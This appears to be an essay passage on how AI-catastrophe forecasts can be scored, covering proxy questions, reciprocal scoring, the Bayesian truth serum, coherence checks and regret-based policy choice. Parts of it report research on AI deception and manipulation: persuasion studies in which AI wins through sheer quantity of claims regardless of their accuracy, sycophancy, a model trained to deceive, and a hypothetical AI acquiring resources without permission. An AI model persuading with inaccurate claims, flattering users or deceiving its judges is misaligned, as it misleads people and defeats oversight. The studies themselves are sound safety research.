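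The remaining possibility is that neither camp could recognise the better estimate because the available evidence doesn't single one out. This fits the results well. The participants understood the arguments, responded to events, and found no argument strong enough to move them far. But a stalemate is what all the explanations predict, so further debates of the same kind won't separate them. Experiments that change one condition at a time could:

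| Possible cause | What researchers could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Give some participants, chosen at random, several times as many hours | Their forecasts come closer together than the others' |
| Weak incentives | Vary the prizes on hard questions whose answers the researchers already know | Higher prizes bring the camps closer to the truth |
| Different worldviews | Measure trust in long theoretical arguments beforehand, using subjects other than AI | It predicts forecasts of AI risk even after the debate |
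| Stubbornness or loyalty | Present the same argument as coming from an ally or an opponent | People accept it more often from an ally |

To find out whether the camps failed to agree because no answer is available yet, researchers would need a comparison that neither study included. They could give the same camps, in the same format, obscure historical cases whose outcomes the participants don't know. Some case files would contain decisive evidence, and others only hints. If the camps agreed on the truth in the first kind of case but stayed apart in the second, we would know that they can recognise a better estimate when the evidence allows it. Their failure to agree on AI would then be better explained by a lack of decisive evidence than by an inability to judge it.

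### Why a change of mind is not recognition

Even if the sceptics had all moved to 20 per cent during the debate, that wouldn't have shown that 20 per cent was the better estimate, because the concerned group might have persuaded them just by speaking better rather than by having better evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these can differ. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

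The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight hours on paid research. Compared with a chat about something non-political, they raised agreement by 8.3 points. The AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

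The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems made 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and were no more persuasive than debaters who had returned for extra coaching.

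Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Across kinds of persuader, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

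So people can change their minds, feel better informed and still be no better at telling a sound case from an unsound one. Most of the change also faded. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Persuasion can also lead people towards the truth. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a conversation with an AI that presented evidence durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite that work alongside a study in which AI systems persuaded people to adopt such theories. If a similar method can move people in either direction, we can't infer from its success which direction was right.

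Unlike these participants, the forecasters in the institute's studies had weeks to check claims, opponents to point out mistakes, and moderators to keep the discussion fair, so they may well be much harder to fool. But that also makes the lack of movement in their estimates difficult to interpret, because a careful person and a stubborn one can both hear a weak argument without changing their estimate. To measure how well people recognize the better estimate, researchers could ask equally skilled persuaders to argue for a high and a low estimate of a quantity whose true value the researchers had withheld, then count how often the listeners moved closer to that value.

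## Methods that try to supply a missing score

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 in time for the score to be useful, so researchers have tried scoring something else: events that happen sooner, other people's forecasts, the consistency of one person's probabilities, or the policies a government might choose.

### What a proper score does

Forecasting tournaments use proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. The Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast, is one example. If she believes the probability of an event is p but reports r, her expected penalty is

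p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect the last term, so the penalty is smallest when r equals p.

Some sensible-looking rules don't have this property. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster believes that an event has a 20 per cent chance. If she reports 20 per cent, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. If she reports zero, it is only 0.20, so she does better by misreporting her belief. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.16 if she reports 20 per cent and 0.20 if she reports zero.

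With enough questions, a proper score also shows which forecasters are more accurate. But it can't reward honesty or reveal accuracy until somebody knows the outcome.

### Proxy questions

A proxy question resolves soon and bears on a larger question that doesn't. Suppose the proxy is whether, by 2030, a developer will have to shut down an AI system that has been acquiring money and computers without permission. A concerned forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. She gives such a shutdown a 60 per cent chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance in a safe one. Her probability of a shutdown is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28 per cent. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of catastrophe to 0.12/0.28, or 43 per cent. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.08/0.72, or 11 per cent.

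Two sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. One agrees with her about what a shutdown would mean, while the other thinks it has a 20 per cent chance in either kind of world:

| | Chance of a shutdown | Catastrophe: estimate now | After a shutdown | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 28% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Sceptic who agrees about its relevance | 20.4% | 1% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
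| Sceptic who thinks it irrelevant | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

After a shutdown, the gap in percentage points between the concerned forecaster and each sceptic is wider than before. The second sceptic accepts that the shutdown happened but has no reason to change her forecast. A proper score for the proxy would also be nearly the same for all three people, because their forecasts of a shutdown are so similar.

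*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes disagreement about how likely an indicator is from disagreement about how it would affect the main question. The indicator's outcome provides a score only for forecasts of the indicator itself.

CSET found both kinds of disagreement when it tested proxy questions on Foretell, its crowd-forecasting platform. The large question was how the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would develop over five years. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, then divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve and those who didn't. It broke the question into measurable parts and compared both groups' forecasts with more than 2,700 crowd forecasts from nearly 400 people.

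The two groups differed most clearly on public confidence in the military, the revenue of large technology companies, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. On all three, the crowd was closer to the people who expected no improvement. CSET compares the crowd to a reliable third party who can arbitrate such disagreements. But nearly half of the optimists thought that a stronger US technology sector would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group agreed. Even a perfect forecast of the sector's strength wouldn't settle whether that strength would improve the relationship. CSET describes the trial as a proof of concept, and it hopes that participants' expectations will change but doesn't report that they did.

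### Conditional trees for AI risk

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for better proxies for AI risk by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named earlier events that would change this estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at such events and shows the probability of extinction at the end of each path. The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

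Each question's score was its "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate of the risk of extinction. This depends on how much each possible answer would change her estimate and how likely she thinks that answer is, so a question about an alarming event usually scores low if she considers the event almost impossible. A question would score 100 per cent if its answer removed all her uncertainty about extinction.

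Eight sceptical superforecasters compared some of the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. Even so, the best question in the study scored only 6.3 per cent with this group. That question was whether, by 2050, AI systems will have unintentionally killed more than a million people without an effective global response. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence by 2040 scored 0.14 per cent.

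Some of the high scores depend on one person. The highest-scoring question resolving by 2030 is whether AI systems will be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5 per cent chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. This route therefore accounted for half of that person's total estimate (0.5 per cent of 10 per cent is 0.05 per cent). Their score for the question was 25 per cent, compared with an average of 3.6 per cent.

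The study also found disagreements about relevance like the invented one above. If no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned by 2070, the concerned experts would multiply their estimates of extinction by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of such a system as a sign that there might be no highly capable AI at all.

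In a follow-up survey, seven superforecasters considered combinations of four alarming events. If all four happened, their average estimate would rise from 0.94 to about 10 per cent, still below the concerned experts' average of 17 per cent before any of the events had happened. These are small groups, and none of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant. The figures also depend on people's predictions of their own reactions, which researchers can start to check in 2030.

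The institute has since invited the public to forecast its main question and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus, along with questions that combine them. Anyone will be able to score the indicator forecasts when they resolve, but people will still have to judge how much each answer should change an estimate of extinction.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts without a known outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with good track records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and her prize shrinks with the squared distance between her prediction and that median. If she expects the other team to work hard and be accurate, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

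They tested this in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another competed for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a prize draw that ignored accuracy. On the main measure, the group that tried to match the panel was as accurate as the Brier-score group, and both were more accurate than the prize-draw group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that people considered possible, the Brier-score group did slightly better.

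This is good evidence that trying to match a panel's forecasts can motivate people just as well as trying to match real outcomes. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes accurately, so their forecasts gave the others a good target. On AI catastrophe, the panel would have no outcome to aim at either.

A second study used the method on questions without answers. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under 13 different policies, such as a mask mandate or a ban on large gatherings. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the teams' high ranking of a three-week stay-at-home order, although Karger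 and colleagues note that the studies examined different versions of that policy.

The forecasters also predicted the total number of deaths without a new policy. Their median was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. If the other team's median was close to 280,000, a forecaster would have got an almost perfect score by predicting that number and lost prize money by predicting 379,000, even though 379,000 was almost exactly right.

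This happens because the score doesn't measure errors that everyone shares. Each estimate equals θ + b + eᵢ, where θ is the truth, b is the shared error and eᵢ is the forecaster's own error. If the individual errors largely cancel, the other team's median is about θ + b. The distance between a forecaster's estimate and that median is then about |eᵢ|, which doesn't include b. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical model by assuming that each person's information is unbiased, which makes b zero. But teams that read the same epidemiological models and news stories may well make the same mistake.

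A forecaster may also gain by ignoring something that only she knows. If she has read an important article in a language that few others understand, the other team's median won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. But one person who finds it may hardly move the team's median. A diverse group needs its members to contribute what the others don't know, and reciprocal scoring gives them little reward for doing so.

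Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. If three of them win a prize for giving the same number of deaths from future pandemics, they can all say zero. Karger and colleagues show that this stops working if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and if everyone who does the research expects the others to reach the same conclusion. In the AI debate, sceptics and concerned experts don't expect that of each other. A forecaster judged against a panel of sceptics should therefore give a low estimate of the risk, and one judged against concerned experts a high one, so the choice of panel largely determines which estimate wins.

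*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and extends it to judging questions, explanations and policies. Reciprocal scoring may be a good way to get careful work from people who would otherwise guess, but it measures how well they predict other careful people's estimates, not whether their own estimates are right.

### The Bayesian truth serum and its use on AI models

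Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) also scores people against each other, but it doesn't simply reward agreement. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. She gets one score for the accuracy of her prediction and another for her own answer. The score for answer k is

log(actual share giving k / predicted share giving k),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected.

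Suppose a survey asks whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5 per cent. People predict that 30 per cent will say yes and 70 per cent no, but 40 per cent say yes and 60 per cent no. With natural logarithms, a yes scores log(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, and a no scores log(0.60/0.70), or about −0.15.

Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A person who believes the risk is high expects more people to share that belief than a sceptic does. She therefore expects the sceptics' predictions to pull the average prediction below the true share, which would make her own answer more common than predicted. In the example, the yes answers score better whether the risk is 50 per cent or one in a million.

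The method works best when it asks respondents for facts they know about themselves. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People who claimed to recognise invented items lost heavily, and paying people by their scores made them answer more truthfully.

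*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the serum to train language models not to tell users what they want to hear. It notes two conditions, identified by Prelec, under which honest and deceptive answers score almost the same: people already know how common each answer is, or they give the same answer for different reasons. Both are likely in the debate about AI risk, where researchers publish surveys of people's estimates and two people may say 20 per cent because they fear different things. The paper also describes a group of training answers that had converged on one option while the predictions had not. These answers still received high scores, because that option was more common than predicted.

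*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related method, peer prediction, to judging AI models more capable than their judge. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer to a question before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that the expert assigns to the first model's actual answer. If seeing the second model's answer raises that probability from 25 to 50 per cent, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If every model always gives the same fixed answer, no model's answer helps to predict another's, and all the rewards are zero.

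Qiu and colleagues used this reward to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to deceive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. An AI judge that rated the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were five to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

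These results are encouraging for getting honest answers from models that people can't easily check. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the models and experts share the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and diverse pool can approximately replace this assumption if the differences in beliefs are limited. Diversity helps because a lie designed to fool one expert is less likely to fool many. But an honest model can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may share their mistakes. The researchers could confirm that truthfulness had improved because they had the correct answers to their test questions.

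According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, honest reporting is only one of several stable outcomes in earlier versions of peer prediction, and uninformative reports can earn at least as high a reward. The method also fails if a person's private information is statistically unrelated to the reports used to score her. One of the paper's attempts to reward honest grading failed for this reason.

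### Coherence checks

We can also test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose she gives a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe from the misuse of AI, 6 per cent for one from loss of control, and 15 per cent for either. If the definitions rule out both happening, the last figure should be 10 per cent.

Someone could exploit this mistake by betting at her prices. He buys a ticket from her for $4 that pays $100 if there is a misuse catastrophe, and another for $6 that pays $100 if there is a loss of control. He sells her a ticket for $15 that pays $100 in either case. If he owes her $100, she also owes him $100, so he keeps $5 whatever happens. This set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

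In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to test AI forecasters without waiting for outcomes. They asked 15 models for the probabilities that stock returns would fall within various ranges, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make against each model per dollar of total stakes. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents against the most coherent model to 20 cents against the least. The most widely used model in the study was less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant details in a prompt could increase its incoherence tenfold.

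The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence may therefore be a useful warning sign, at least for these models and questions. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. Similarly, a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 20 per cent can both be coherent, if each person's other probabilities are consistent with that estimate.

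Correcting an incoherent set of forecasts can improve it whatever happens. If the forecaster above changed 4, 6 and 15 per cent to about 5.7, 7.7 and 13.3 per cent, the total squared error of her three forecasts would fall by about 0.0008 under every possible outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the same principle to find improvements when a model gives inconsistent probabilities for one event, for a second event given the first, and for both together. The gain is certain but small. If the evidence justifies a probability of 1 per cent, 13.3 per cent is hardly a better answer than 15.

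McCaslin and colleagues built a coherence check into their survey. If a respondent gave an event a 20 per cent chance, and extinction a 10 per cent chance if that event happened, her overall estimate of extinction had to be at least 2 per cent. If it was lower, the software prompted her to revise her answers. She could raise the overall estimate or lower either of the other two, and the check gave her no reason to prefer one correction over another.

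### Scoring policies instead of probabilities

A government may be able to choose a policy without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues helped develop at RAND, starts with candidate policies and tests them against many possible futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again. They prefer a policy that does reasonably well across the futures to one that is best only if a particular forecast is right.

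One common way to score a policy is by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Here is an invented example with two possible worlds:

| Policy | Payoff, low-risk world | Payoff, high-risk world | Regret, low-risk world | Regret, high-risk world | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −100 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Proceed with conditions | 7 | −20 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
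| Pause | −10 | −5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Proceeding with conditions has the smallest maximum regret. It avoids the worst mistakes in both worlds, though it isn't the best policy in either. This result doesn't require estimating the probability of the high-risk world.

Someone had to decide that both worlds belong in the table. A person who thinks the high-risk world is impossible will remove it and choose to proceed, while a person who thinks the low-risk world is impossible will choose to pause. The choice depends just as much on the payoffs. If the conditions work less well and their payoff in the high-risk world is −30 instead of −20, their maximum regret rises to 25 and pausing becomes the better choice. People who disagreed about the probability may now disagree about whether safeguards would hold in a system that nobody has built.

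Probabilities can show how much of the advisers' original disagreement affects the choice of policy. With the payoffs in the table, proceeding with conditions has the highest expected payoff when the probability of the high-risk world is between about 3.6 and 53 per cent. Two advisers who say 5 and 50 per cent should therefore recommend the same policy. An adviser who says 1 per cent should prefer to proceed, and could reasonably object that maximum regret gives an unlikely world as much weight as a likely one.

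Unlike the evidence for a forecasting method, the evidence for this method comes from simulations. Analysts can show that a policy succeeds in thousands of simulated futures, but the simulations rely on assumptions about how the world works. Testing policies this way is useful under deep uncertainty if people can agree on a range of assumptions to test. Even then, success in simulations can't show that a policy would prevent a real catastrophe.

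### What a diverse group could search for

Hong and Page's model needs many possible answers and a way to tell which of two is better. Some of these methods create tasks with both, but none provides a score for the probability of catastrophe.

People from different fields will think of different warning signs when looking for good proxy questions, and value of information gives each question a score. But the score depends on whose estimate might change, and McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that the two camps wanted to know different things, as in the 2023 debate. The camps could instead use a common standard, such as how much they expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues calculated a measure of this kind, which they call the value of discrimination.

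They also found that good questions are hard to recognise quickly. To save the concerned experts' time, colleagues who knew their views helped to screen the 75 questions. As a check, the researchers randomly picked one question that both the colleagues and the superforecasters had ranked in the bottom half. This question, whether AI systems would be buying goods and services on their own by 2030, came second among the experts' questions for that year. With screening this unreliable, testing proposals more carefully may help more than gathering more of them.

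Searching for contradictions suits a diverse group better because anyone can check the result with arithmetic. A demographer might notice that a forecaster thinks extinction is more likely than a halving of the world's population, even though extinction would include a halving. Adding questions to Andrews and Sarkar's test can never reduce the amount of incoherence it reveals. A group with many kinds of knowledge can therefore keep finding errors that a narrower group would miss, until each forecaster's probabilities are consistent.

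Reciprocal scoring doesn't create a similar search, because a forecaster who discovers a new danger gains nothing from it unless she expects the other team to take it into account too.

Designing policies comes closest to the relay, once people have agreed on the worlds and how to value the outcomes. Suppose someone proposes to proceed with conditions and pause automatically if certain tests reveal danger. If this policy is worth 6 in the low-risk world and −10 in the high-risk one, its regrets are 4 and 5. Everyone can see that its maximum regret of 5 is lower than the previous best of 15, and the next person can start from this policy.

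However, a new proposal can change the scores of the old ones. Suppose someone adds to the original three policies a plan to destroy all advanced AI chips, which has a payoff of −60 in the low-risk world and 5 in the high-risk one. Its maximum regret is 70, so the group rejects it. But the best payoff in the high-risk world is now 5 instead of −5, which raises the maximum regret of proceeding with conditions from 15 to 25. Pausing still has a maximum regret of 20, so the group now chooses it. In Hong and Page's model, an answer keeps its score whatever else people propose. A group can regain this property by scoring policies against a fixed standard, such as the worst loss it is willing to accept.

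The payoffs would still be estimates. The automatic pause is worth −10 in the high-risk world only if the tests reveal the danger in time, and a varied red team could look for ways to fool those tests.
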